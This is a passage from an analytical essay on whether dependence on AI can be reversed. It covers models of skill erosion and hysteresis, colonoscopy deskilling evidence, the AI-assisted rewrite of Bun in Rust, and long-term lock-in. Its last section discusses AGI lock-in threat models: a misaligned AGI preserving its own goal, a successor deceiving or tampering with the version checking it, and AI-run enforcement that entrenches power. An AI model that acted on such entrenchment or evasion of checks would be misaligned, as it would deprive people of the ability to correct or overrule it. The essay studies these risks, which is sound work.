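Each hospital now gets 5.5 and would get 6.5 if all twelve switched, but a hospital that switched alone would drop to 1. Once five have switched, the others gain by following. An authority that could order or pay five hospitals to switch would therefore get all twelve to do so. Without such an authority or an agreement that the hospitals trust, the old system could last indefinitely.

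Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a similar trap among college students who used TikTok and Instagram. The students benefited from both platforms by the usual measure, which takes other people's use as given. The estimated benefit became negative when the researchers also counted the harm a platform does to people who stay off it while others use it. Active users would have preferred that the platform did not exist, but they kept using it.

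This is good evidence that people, at least students, can be trapped by one another's choices, but not that the trap is permanent. A ban, or a large enough group leaving together, could end it, and nobody would have to rebuild a lost skill first.

### What makes a return impossible

A return that costs too much today may become affordable later, unless something removes the possibility altogether. The most direct way is for the alternative's skills, parts or knowledge to disappear. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models how this could happen to people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. They build this ability by exploring, for example by diagnosing faults and testing alternatives, and they lose it when AI does the exploring for them. Write *z* for their ability and *s* for how much they explore, both between 0 and 1. With Battu's illustrative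 numbers, ability changes at the rate

4*s* *z*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*

The first term is the ability people gain by exploring, and the second is the ability they lose through disuse. The first term contains *z* squared, so people with little ability left gain very little from exploring, perhaps because they have no mentors or experience to build on. Below a certain level, they lose ability faster than they regain it, even after the AI is gone.

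Battu sets *s* at 0.85 for a workforce that doesn't use AI, which puts the threshold for recovery at about 0.05. A fully able workforce could lose nine-tenths of its ability and still recover if it gave up AI completely. If it kept using AI for some tasks and *s* rose only to 0.6, the threshold would be about 0.21. These figures are not estimates for any real workforce. The threshold exists only because Battu assumes that ability is harder to rebuild when little remains. If rebuilding were relatively easiest when little remained, people would recover smoothly.

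Lost ability also makes it harder to leave a routine that no longer suits the circumstances. In Battu's model, halving ability roughly squares the chance of escape, so a 10 percent chance in a given year becomes about 1 percent. Daily work may look as efficient as ever because the routine still handles familiar tasks.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another model, in which recovery depends on how much capacity for relearning remains. Recovery took 28 time units when this capacity was 0.25 and 78 when it was 0.01. The paper calls dependence practically irreversible when institutions retain very little of this capacity. But people in the model still recovered, and a 25-fold drop in capacity made recovery less than three times as long. Whether such a delay makes a path unviable depends on how long society can wait. A hospital, for example, cannot postpone surgery for years while its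 staff relearn.

People may also lose the ability to notice and correct mistakes. They decide whether to switch systems based on the gain they expect, so if nobody at a hospital can recognise a bad schedule, nobody will see a reason to replace the scheduler, however much they would gain. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that firms that cut experienced staff may maintain their output but lose the ability to recover when something breaks.

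Bellanca uses the term *correction capacity* for the ability to turn errors and complaints into actual changes. He separates it from contestability, because a hospital might be free to leave its vendor but have no way to get a fault fixed. In his simplest version, he multiplies contestability, *D*, by correction capacity, *C*, to get the share of a technology's use that people can effectively adapt and correct. If this share does λ of good per unit and the rest does ψ of harm, the technology helps on balance only when

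*D* × *C* > ψ / (λ + ψ)

If λ is 3 and ψ is 2, the product of a city's contestability and correction capacity has to exceed 0.4 for a more powerful AI system to do good. A city with a contestability of 0.8 and a correction capacity of 0.4 scores 0.32, so a more powerful system would do it more harm. Raising correction capacity to 0.6 would bring the score to 0.48, and the same system would then do good.

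Collecting more data does not by itself correct a system. Suppose a vendor's system sets the cleaning time between operations and always allows four minutes less than its best estimate, because that suits the vendor. If loss is measured as the average squared error, and uncertainty about the right time adds 9, the total loss is 9 + 4², or 25. Perfect monitoring would remove the 9 but leave the 16. Bellanca concludes that only a transfer of authority over the setting can remove the rest. An organisation that has lost the ability to correct the system can regain it by bringing in outside auditors with the power to order changes, as long as someone still knows what a good schedule looks like.

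A return can also become impossible because the people in control benefit from preventing it. In Bellanca's model, people become more dependent on a system as they use it, which makes closing it off more profitable. Suppose a vendor would lose $1 million a year in other business by refusing to let hospitals export their records, but could charge each dependent hospital an extra $200,000 a year. Refusing would lose money with four dependent hospitals but make money with twelve. Bellanca acknowledges that the incentive could weaken if extreme dependence brought in regulators or drove customers to substitutes.

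The vendor also needs a way to enforce its refusal. It can rely on a contract, but a legislature can override it, much as nationalisation removed the obstacles to replacing Britain's old coal wagons. Resistance from those who benefit from closure can alone make a return impossible only if they can defeat everyone who might overrule them.

### Closing at one level and reopening at another

Between an easy return and an impossible one lies hysteresis, where undoing a change takes more than removing what caused it. Bellanca models it with assets that close when pressure rises to one level and reopen only when it falls to a lower one. Pressure here means how strongly the people who control the assets favour closing them. Take three assets that the city needs if it is to keep its options open:

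| Asset | Closes at | Reopens at |
|---|---|---|
| Connections for other firms' software | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Export of patient records | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The city's own technical team | 0.7 | 0.1 |

As pressure rises from zero to 0.4, the city keeps its software connections, its ability to export its records and its technical team. At 0.8 it has lost all three. When pressure falls back to 0.4, the software connections have returned, but the city still cannot export its records and has no technical team, although it had both at the same pressure on the way up. It has all three again only when pressure drops to 0.1.

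How much stays closed also depends on how high pressure went before it fell:

| Highest pressure | Assets closed at that point | Still closed after a return to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 |

A regulator who reversed the trend at a pressure of 0.55 could reopen all three assets by lowering pressure to 0.4, a fall of 0.15, but one who waited until 0.8 would have to lower it to 0.1, a fall of 0.7.

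If an asset's reopening level were below zero, the asset would stay closed even after all the pressure had gone. This goes beyond Bellanca's model, where every reopening level lies within the range that pressure can reach. In practice, the lowest pressure that can be reached may well be above zero. If courts and voters would not let a regulator push pressure below 0.2, the city would never get back its technical team, which has a reopening level of 0.1.

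Bellanca's working paper explains how a delay could arise, but he does not calibrate the model to data, so nobody can use it to say how far pressure would have to fall in a real cloud market.

### Do the assets have to differ?

Bellanca claims that the delay vanishes if all assets are equally reversible. His own equation does not support this. It measures the difference between the way up and the way down by counting, at a given pressure, the assets for which

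reopening level ≤ current pressure < closing level ≤ highest pressure

Three identical assets that close at 0.6 and reopen at 0.3 all meet this condition at a pressure of 0.4 after a peak of 0.8. All three were open at 0.4 as pressure rose but are still closed when it falls back to that level, so each reopens with a delay. If one asset closed and reopened at 0.5, another at 0.6 and another at 0.7, they would differ but there would be no delay. The gap between each asset's closing and reopening levels causes the delay, while differences among assets only make the closing and reopening more gradual.

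The mistake matters because Bellanca proposes to test his theory by checking whether assets differ in how reversible they are. A researcher who applied this test to a hundred equally restrictive cloud contracts would find no difference between them, and would wrongly expect customers to leave easily once the pressure eased.

A delay can also occur when people are identical. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) simulates people who all learn and forget at the same rates. Each person either works alone and earns an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, or uses AI and earns a fixed amount. People tend to copy those who earn more. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use.

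A population of experts starts to adopt AI only if AI's payoff exceeds 1, the value of expert work. Once everyone relies on AI, its payoff has to fall below 0.32 before they return to working alone. Someone who gives up AI at that point has almost no skill, gets little from their work while relearning, and may go back to AI before anyone wants to copy them.

The speed of relearning determines that lower level, which rises to 0.49 if relearning is twice as fast. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the level, but it does affect how quickly a temporary advantage can trap people. In another set of simulations, where people sometimes switched at random, Lambiotte temporarily raised the payoff from using AI from 0.6 to 1.2. The population always returned to low AI use when the rise lasted 15 time units, but never did within the simulated period when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use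 of AI about once a week, 17 units is around four months. When people forgot at a quarter of the speed, the advantage had to last more than twice as long to trap them.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, found that differences between people can weaken lock-in. In the simplest version of their model, everyone working without AI has the population's average skill. Adoption jumps when AI's benefit rises to 0.925 and falls back only when the benefit drops to 0.325. When the model includes each person's own history, the two thresholds are about 0.96 and 0.79, so a much smaller drop reverses the jump. People who keep working without AI stay more skilled than average, so others still have a good reason to copy them.

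In their model, the sameness of AI output also limits its adoption. If everyone's AI-assisted work looks alike, it loses value, which gives some people a reason to stop using AI. More varied output would remove that reason and make widespread adoption harder to reverse. A society could then produce more varied stories and slogans but find it harder to write them without AI.

The exact thresholds in both models depend on the chosen parameters, and Lambiotte did not calibrate his model to data. The models are therefore better evidence about what can cause a delay than about how long one would last.

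### Dependence that only accumulates

Shu and Wei describe how an organisation grows dependent on AI in its daily work, and their equations include no level at which the dependence reverses. Write *m* for how well the surrounding work fits a system. In each period,

new *m* = old *m* + δ × the system's share of tasks

Staff redesign their dashboards around the AI's output, managers cut posts, and procedures for exceptions fall out of use. In Shu and Wei's equation, *m* never declines, even if the organisation stops using the system. In Bellanca's model, dependence fades at a constant rate unless further use renews it. His assumption seems more realistic for dashboards, which go out of date anyway. Shu and Wei's may be more realistic for a training programme that the hospital has closed, since it will not restart by itself.

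Even their version does not rule out a return, because any system improves its fit by doing the work. If δ is 0.1 and an AI scheduler handles every task for ten periods, it gains a lead of 1. A team of clerks would catch up if they then did all the scheduling for ten periods. The hospital would have to accept worse schedules until then, and the longer it had relied on the AI, the longer catching up would take.

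Shu and Wei call a decision irreversible if reversing it would probably cost a great deal, even if it is possible. They also point out that small risks add up when a system acts very often. If each automated action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, such as destroying the only copy of a patient's records, 100,000 independent actions carry a risk of about 9.5 percent of at least one such loss. Managers may therefore underestimate the total risk if they look only at a low error rate per action.

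Shu and Wei expect organisations to hand over authority in small steps. A hospital might let an AI recommend a schedule, then carry out routine changes, and later handle exceptions. Each step saves time, and none looks irreversible. Shu and Wei admit that their framework still needs calibration, so the hospital cannot use it to identify which step would be irreversible.

### Signs to check in advance

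Since nobody can observe the threshold directly, an observer has to check whether the things needed for a return are still there.

| What to find out | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff cope without AI? | Withdraw it briefly and set an unfamiliar problem | Staff who have used AI longer take longer to find the cause |
| Can reviewers still catch mistakes? | Plant known errors in the AI's output | They catch fewer each year |
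| Do complaints lead to changes? | Follow a sample of them to the end | The vendor records faults but the settings stay the same |
| Does past use still matter? | Compare teams that use AI equally now but have different histories | Teams with heavier past use do worse on new tasks |
| Who could order a return? | List everyone with the authority and what each would lose | Everyone on the list profits from the present system |

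Battu proposes testing staff on unfamiliar problems, arguing that output on routine work can hide the loss of ability. He also proposes an experiment that would test for hysteresis more directly. Researchers would randomly assign teams to reach the same level of AI use by different routes, then compare their performance on new tasks. If the teams performed equally well, only current use would matter, and the threshold in his model would be unnecessary. Any gap in performance could be studied further by giving the teams more training to see whether it closes.

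Shu and Wei suggest tracking how often people override the AI. A falling rate could mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that the AI has improved. Planting errors helps to distinguish the two, because an attentive reviewer should still catch them when real errors become rare.

Average skill can also be misleading. In Lambiotte's simulations, populations with the same AI use and the same average skill ended in opposite states, depending on who had the skill. In one case, skill held by people working without AI contributed about three times as much to a return as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill was fading. A hospital should therefore count the clerks who still practise the paper procedure, not only those who once learned it.

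The council should also note when the clerks who can teach the procedure will leave. If the last of them retires in five years, and training a successor takes two, the council has three years to start. *AI Debris* (2026) observes that organisations often expect human capability to return once they remove an AI system. After that clerk retires, the council could remove the scheduler and hire twelve new clerks, but it would have nobody to teach them.

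## Does AI make it easier or harder to go back?

In 1970 American farmers were growing a corn monoculture that they soon had to abandon quickly. Most of their corn was hybrid, which seed companies produce by planting two parent lines in the same field and letting one pollinate the other. Workers used to pull the tassels off the female parent by hand so that it couldn't pollinate itself. During the 1960s companies saved those wages by switching to plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a trait that prevents a plant from making pollen. A corn plant inherits its cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, from its mother. Farmers could still choose among many hybrids, but 85 to 90 percent of the 1970 crop carried this one trait, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

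A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was unusually destructive to plants with the trait. It spread from Florida to Minnesota and Ontario in about six months. Bauer reports a harvest about 700 million bushels below the forecast of 4.8 billion, a loss of 15 percent, though drought caused part of it. Pataky (2020) reports a yield 16 percent below the previous year's. Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, gives a much higher figure of 25 percent.

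The industry had some warning. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), a plant pathologist recalls a different blight that attacked the male-sterile parents in seed fields and largely spared the others. When he and a colleague planted pairs of lines that differed only in their cytoplasm, only the male-sterile ones were susceptible. In autumn 1968 he urged seed producers to go back to ordinary cytoplasm and got a hostile reply. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) nevertheless argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology rather than a blunder by breeders. Both accounts can be right, since companies could not tell from a warning about one disease that a worse one was two years away.

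Growers changed their seed quickly. Shike reports that for 1971 the industry had enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half a crop. Some farmers had to plant inferior seed, and companies sold new resistant hybrids without the usual long trials. The 1971 harvest still set a record, but Bauer attributes that year's mild blight mainly to cool, dry weather. The problem was over by the 1972 planting season.

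### Why the corn came back

The return was possible because the old seed still existed, partly by chance. One seed company, Pioneer, had a new hybrid that it had not yet converted to the Texas trait, and farmers drove long distances to see a healthy 15-acre field of it in Indiana. Companies that relied on the vulnerable corn also had to keep growing some of the safe kind. A male-sterile plant has no pollen, so to reproduce the line a company has to pollinate it from a fertile version with the same genes in the nucleus but ordinary cytoplasm.

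A small stock was enough, because one kernel grows into a plant that bears several hundred. Skills multiply much more slowly. If only one clerk still knows the hospitals' paper procedure, and everyone who learns it can train one other person every two years, it would take eight years to have a trained clerk for each of the twelve hospitals.

Pulling tassels by hand was also easy to teach, and companies hired teenagers to do it again. But the wages made seed more expensive, so the incentive that had created the monoculture remained after the blight, and companies soon looked for a way to stop paying them. *Diversity and Suitability for Hybrid Production of Different Sources* (Gracen and Grogan, 1974) described seed growers already adopting other kinds of male sterility that resisted the new fungus.

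The United States had a much harder time relearning how to make a material codenamed Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish its W76 nuclear warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Relearning the process delayed the programme by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost. Scientists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, later explained that the original material had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known the impurity mattered.

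In both cases somebody had the authority, the money and a strong reason to go back. Seed companies could take living plants out of storage, while the weapons agency had to repeat research that its predecessors had never fully understood. AI could make recoveries like the weapons agency's more common by causing skills to lapse, but it could also make them easier by doing some of the rebuilding.

### Working without the machine

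The best-known evidence that professionals lose ability when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting growths. The software then ran only on some days, as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared examinations without AI from the three months before the centres introduced the software with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after.

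| | Before AI arrived | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The last column shows that doctors found adenomas less often with the software in the second period than without it in the first, which makes the result harder to interpret. Either the loss of skill was large enough to cancel the software's benefit, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation is plausible because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.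 Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible.

The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as would be expected if some of those centres had high rates in the first three months by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

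Even if AI did cause the fall, three months seems too short for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less focused and less motivated when they had to decide without help. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. Attention might recover after a week without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Only a lost skill would therefore make colonoscopy without AI less viable. The study cannot distinguish the two explanations because the researchers never withdrew the software permanently and measured how the doctors performed afterwards. They call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in different periods. A trial that continued for some months after withdrawal would show how much of the ability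 returns.

Newcomers may be at greater risk, since they might never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster than those without one, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill people need to check an AI system's work. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things, not just write the code, learned more. The quiz followed a single short session, so it doesn't measure what people would know after a year in the job.

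People also have to be hired before they can learn on the job. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of older workers in the same jobs. Economists disagree about how much of the relative decline AI caused, because technology firms were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

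If firms do keep hiring fewer beginners, the total size of a profession will be a poor guide to the damage. Take a profession of 3,000 people with 30-year careers, which needs 100 entrants a year. If it admits 50 a year for ten years, it shrinks by only 17 percent, to 2,500. But it has half the usual number of people with under ten years' experience, and twenty years later it will have half the usual number with between 20 and 30 years'. Doubling the intake at that point would restore the headcount, but the new entrants would need at least 20 years to gain the missing experience.

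An AI tutor might also help people relearn faster, which made a return easier in Lambiotte's model. AI could help an organisation record what its experts do before they retire. Such a record would have saved the Fogbank engineers some trouble, but it would not have mentioned the impurity, because the original staff did not know about it.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI has made it easier for at least one software project to change course. Jarred Sumner wrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a programming language called Zig. Zig leaves programmers to decide when a program should release each piece of memory, and mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, automates much of this and rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers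 who knew the code would have needed about a year to move it by hand, without fixing bugs or adding features in the meantime. He says he would never have done that, and that until very recently the choice of language was a "one-way decision" for a project like Bun.

In May 2026 Sumner moved Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model at once. He spent three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy translated each file and at least two others looked for mistakes. Further copies repaired the code until it compiled and then passed Bun's existing tests. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. At public prices, the AI would have cost about $165,000.

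Bun's rewrite with AI took 11 days, which left little time for the old version to change. This avoided a problem that usually ruins rewrites. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because other programmers keep adding features to the old version and the new one has to catch up.

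Sumner is not a neutral witness, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and he used a version of its model that outsiders did not yet have. Some of his claims have outside support. Willison (2026) inspected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and confirmed in July that it was already running the Rust version, before that version's full public release. Prisma, which offers a cloud service built on Bun, found in its own tests that the Rust version behaved better than the stable release, but said the translated code still needed review. Prisma has a commercial interest in Bun working well, but it also had a reason to find faults before its customers did.

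### Who has read the new code?

The port depended on tests that Bun's programmers had written over several years. These tests make nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. They are written in TypeScript, which is neither the old program's language nor the new one's, so they worked equally well on both. Like the fertile corn, they existed for another purpose and made the return possible.

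The translation passed them but still had faults. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the move introduced, all since fixed. In one, the translated code did some necessary work inside a check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the programmers' test version worked but users' copies did not. He also counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes.

Two days after the port was finished, Liu (2026) argued that code nobody on the team has fully read is a black box to its maintainers, however good the tests are, and that they will discover this during a future emergency. Sumner in effect replies that the Rust follows the Zig so closely that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new. He also read much of it himself, comparing the two versions side by side. His answer is good for a translation that keeps the original structure, but weaker for the cleanup that comes next,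 when the team reshapes the code to suit Rust.

Full human review would have used up much of the time saved. The port added about a million lines. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need around 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. AI reviewers avoid that work, but Kim and colleagues' research on correlated errors suggests they might miss some of the same mistakes as the AI that translated the code. That risk may be acceptable for a tool that programmers can downgrade in a minute, but it would be less acceptable for software that controls an operating theatre.

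Most organisations are also less well prepared than Bun. A hospital may have no tests for its scheduling program and no right to see the vendor's code, and the person who wrote the program may have died. Even a good copy of the software may not be enough. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform. UK regulators found that the data arrived intact but the platform began to fail immediately. All the bank's branches and a large proportion of its 5.2 million customers had problems, and service did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. The bank did not use AI to write the platform. But AI speeds up the writing of software, and TSB's trouble began after that stage, when customers started to depend on the new system.

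### What cheaper code leaves expensive

The city's council was deciding whether to pay $20 million to leave its scheduling vendor. Suppose $8 million of that is for software work, such as converting records and rebuilding connections to other systems. The other $12 million is for retraining staff, checking schedules against real patients and running both systems side by side for a while. If AI cuts the cost of the software work by 90 percent, the whole move would cost $12.8 million.

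The council planned ten years ahead and, despite its doubts about the rival system, expected switching to save $18 million. That is more than switching would now cost, so it would leave. Councillors who looked only four years ahead expected to save $12 million, which is still too little to justify the move. Even if AI made the software work free, they would only break even. But the city may gain without switching, because the vendor now risks losing it after a smaller price rise.

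Outside software, writing code is a much smaller part of what it takes to switch. An AI system may help to design a replacement for a gas plant, but the sunk cost of the existing plant would still favour keeping it. A hospital that stopped training people to examine patients unaided would need patients, teachers and years to restart that training. Changing who may practise medicine requires a majority in a legislature, even if AI drafts the bill. The Bun port is therefore strong evidence about programs with good tests, weaker evidence about other software, and very little evidence about professions or institutions.

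Cheap rebuilding could even encourage organisations to discard alternatives. A council that believes it can recreate its old system in a fortnight has little reason to pay for a second supplier. Relying on a rebuild would be sensible if the council needed only the code, but it would also need its former clerks, whom it could not bring back in a fortnight.

Using AI to leave one supplier may also create dependence on another. Suppose the city uses an AI model to replace its scheduling system and ends up with half a million lines of code that no employee has read. Whenever something breaks, the city will need AI to find the fault. Bun already uses AI for part of its maintenance. Automated tests search for bugs around the clock and send them to Claude, which proposes repairs, although people review the proposals. Coding assistants also tend to choose libraries that are already popular, which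 may add to the dependence by steering many such replacements towards the same components.

How serious this is depends on whether a different model could take over. At present one probably could, because the leading models often change places and open ones are only a few months behind. The city would then depend on having some capable AI, but no single company could dictate terms to it. It would be in a worse position if the first supplier also ran the code on its own servers, or if only the newest and most expensive model could maintain the code. Before paying for the move, the council could give a rival's model and two council engineers a week to fix a fault in a sample of the new code. It should also make sure it owns the tests for the code.

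## Could advanced AI fix the course of the future for very long?

A city that is unhappy with its AI supplier can rewrite the code, end the contract or ask the national government to change the law, but only while people can overrule the machine and its owner. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider what a group could do if it used AI to prevent others from overruling its wishes. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years and plausibly trillions. People might never choose to do this.

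### An institution that does not age

Rulers have always struggled to control what happens after their rule. They die, their successors disagree with them, officials disobey, and judges reinterpret what they wrote. AGI might remove each of these obstacles. To explain how, MacAskill imagines a hegemon (a country, company or alliance with more military power than everyone else) that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely.

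The hegemon would first train an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. Its developers would have to solve *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI system the goal they intend and confirming that they have succeeded. If they failed, the future could still be locked in, because a powerful AGI with the wrong goal could use the same methods to preserve that goal, creating a lasting order that nobody had chosen.

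The hegemon would then store copies of the AGI in many places. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a book loses some of its author's meaning and can burn, but an AGI could correct digital errors and respond to physical threats to its computers. Suppose ten sites each have a 1 percent chance of burning down in any year, and the survivors replace whatever burns. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is one in a hundred billion billion. But identical copies share weaknesses, so a single attack might corrupt all ten at once. If such an attack had a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding each year, it would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding within a million years. More copies would not help, so the argument assumes almost perfect security against shared faults.

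The copies also need hardware. If servers last five years, someone has to replace them 200,000 times in a million years. The institution would therefore have to control chip factories, mines and power plants, or be able to rely on the people who did.

As the AGI learned, its weights would change and its goal might drift. The hegemon could reload the original version and have it check whether the current one still follows the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The check works only if the original can judge a successor that knows far more, and if the successor cannot deceive or tamper with it. The original would also have to rule on situations that its makers never imagined. Copies of it would probably agree on an answer, even one its makers might have hated.

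Finally, the AGI needs the means to enforce the constitution. It might run the country, or settle disputes for police and military machines built to obey the constitution. These machines would also watch for anyone trying to build disloyal ones. Unlike human soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, they would refuse only if the constitution required it. The argument assumes that no outsider is strong enough to interfere.

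A global hegemon would face no such outsider on Earth. MacAskill thinks a single country could also do all this within its own borders, and that the arrangement could last if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could bind themselves by a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. This would require much better methods of reading a system's goals from its weights. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that one country might bind itself alone, for example by making an irrevocable threat to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction.

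### Other ways to hold on to power

Institutions run by AGI are one of seven mechanisms MacAskill lists. Three others would give people more control over what comes after them. If people stopped ageing, or could copy their minds onto computers, rulers would never have to hand over power. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training a close imitation of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. People might also design AI or biological successors to share their values. Or they might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief.

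The other three would reduce disruption. A society that had already discovered nearly everything would face no more upheavals from new technology. Concentrating power worldwide would remove competitors. And if territory became much easier to defend than to conquer, which strategists call *defence-dominance*, whoever held it could keep it. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems, in which case the first groups to settle them could hold them indefinitely. A rule such as "finders keepers" might then decide who owns most of the universe's resources. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

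Strong defences would close paths by making it too hard to force change on anyone. Designed minds would close them by ensuring that nobody wanted the alternatives, even though these remained physically possible. A dictator who had designed the population would not need to spy on it. MacAskill also sees a danger for free societies. If morality improves partly because children do not inherit all their parents' opinions, a generation that could choose its successors' opinions might end that improvement, even if it meant well.

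Most of these technologies do not exist yet, but MacAskill argues that a group could start entrenching itself before they do. For example, leaders of a world government who can secure their power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Whether it leads to permanence depends on how the risk changes. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power during the first ten years:

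| Later periods | Chance of still ruling after 1,270 years | After 1.3 million years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years each, 10% risk in each | About 2 in a million | Practically zero |
| Each twice as long as the last, 10% risk in each | 48% | 17% |
| Each twice as long as the last, with half the risk | 81% | 81% |

In the middle row, the risk per year keeps falling, but the leaders will still almost certainly lose power eventually. They can expect to rule indefinitely only if each longer period is safer than the shorter one before it, by enough that the risks add up to a finite total. MacAskill's example assumes that the leaders can meet this demanding condition.

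Assadi thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders may have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-run institutions on its liberal constitution. He quotes John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

### A third less uncertainty

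MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He presents the figure as his own judgement and does not derive it. He also says he is not confident that the events he lists will happen.

Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the long-run future will be either good or bad, with even odds. If the variance fell by a third by 2100, the odds might then be about 79 to 21 in favour of one outcome or the other. The variance would also fall by a third on average if there were a one-in-three chance that the outcome will be certain by 2100 and a two-in-three chance that the odds will still be even. In neither case would a third of all futures disappear.

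The estimate is also about how good the future will be, not how many viable paths it contains. If nine of ten equally good ways of organising society disappeared, the variance in value would stay the same. Someone who cares about keeping alternatives could be more or less worried than MacAskill's figure implies, depending on which alternatives disappear.

### When competition decides

The future could also settle into a form that no ruler chose. Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have picked. His example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

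He names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defences strong enough for each place to ignore its rivals. Suppose a world government has a 50 percent chance of forming, strong coordination has a 40 percent chance if it doesn't, and strong defence has a 30 percent chance if neither of the others exists. The chance of having none of them is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent. If competition always wins when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21 percent. For that minimum to fall below 1 percent, each condition would need a chance of roughly 80 percent.

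MacAskill also lists world government and strong defence as mechanisms for lock-in, because whatever frees people from competition also protects whoever is in charge from being replaced. A policy that guards society against a future nobody chose may therefore make it easier for someone to impose the future they want. Continued competition does not guarantee variety either. Assadi suggests that if technology stopped changing, competition could produce one set of practices and keep it in place indefinitely.

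### Losing influence by being replaced

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could bring about such a future through ordinary decisions to save money. It first explains why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is explicit pressure, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest is that these systems cannot run without people.

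In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy's output, and about 60 percent of output is paid to workers. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn the money to buy it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator cannot mistreat everyone. A harmful ideology spreads only while it has living followers, which limits how many of them it can destroy.

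If AI did the work instead, people could keep their legal right to strike, but an employer who did not need the strikers could ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and be less accountable to them.

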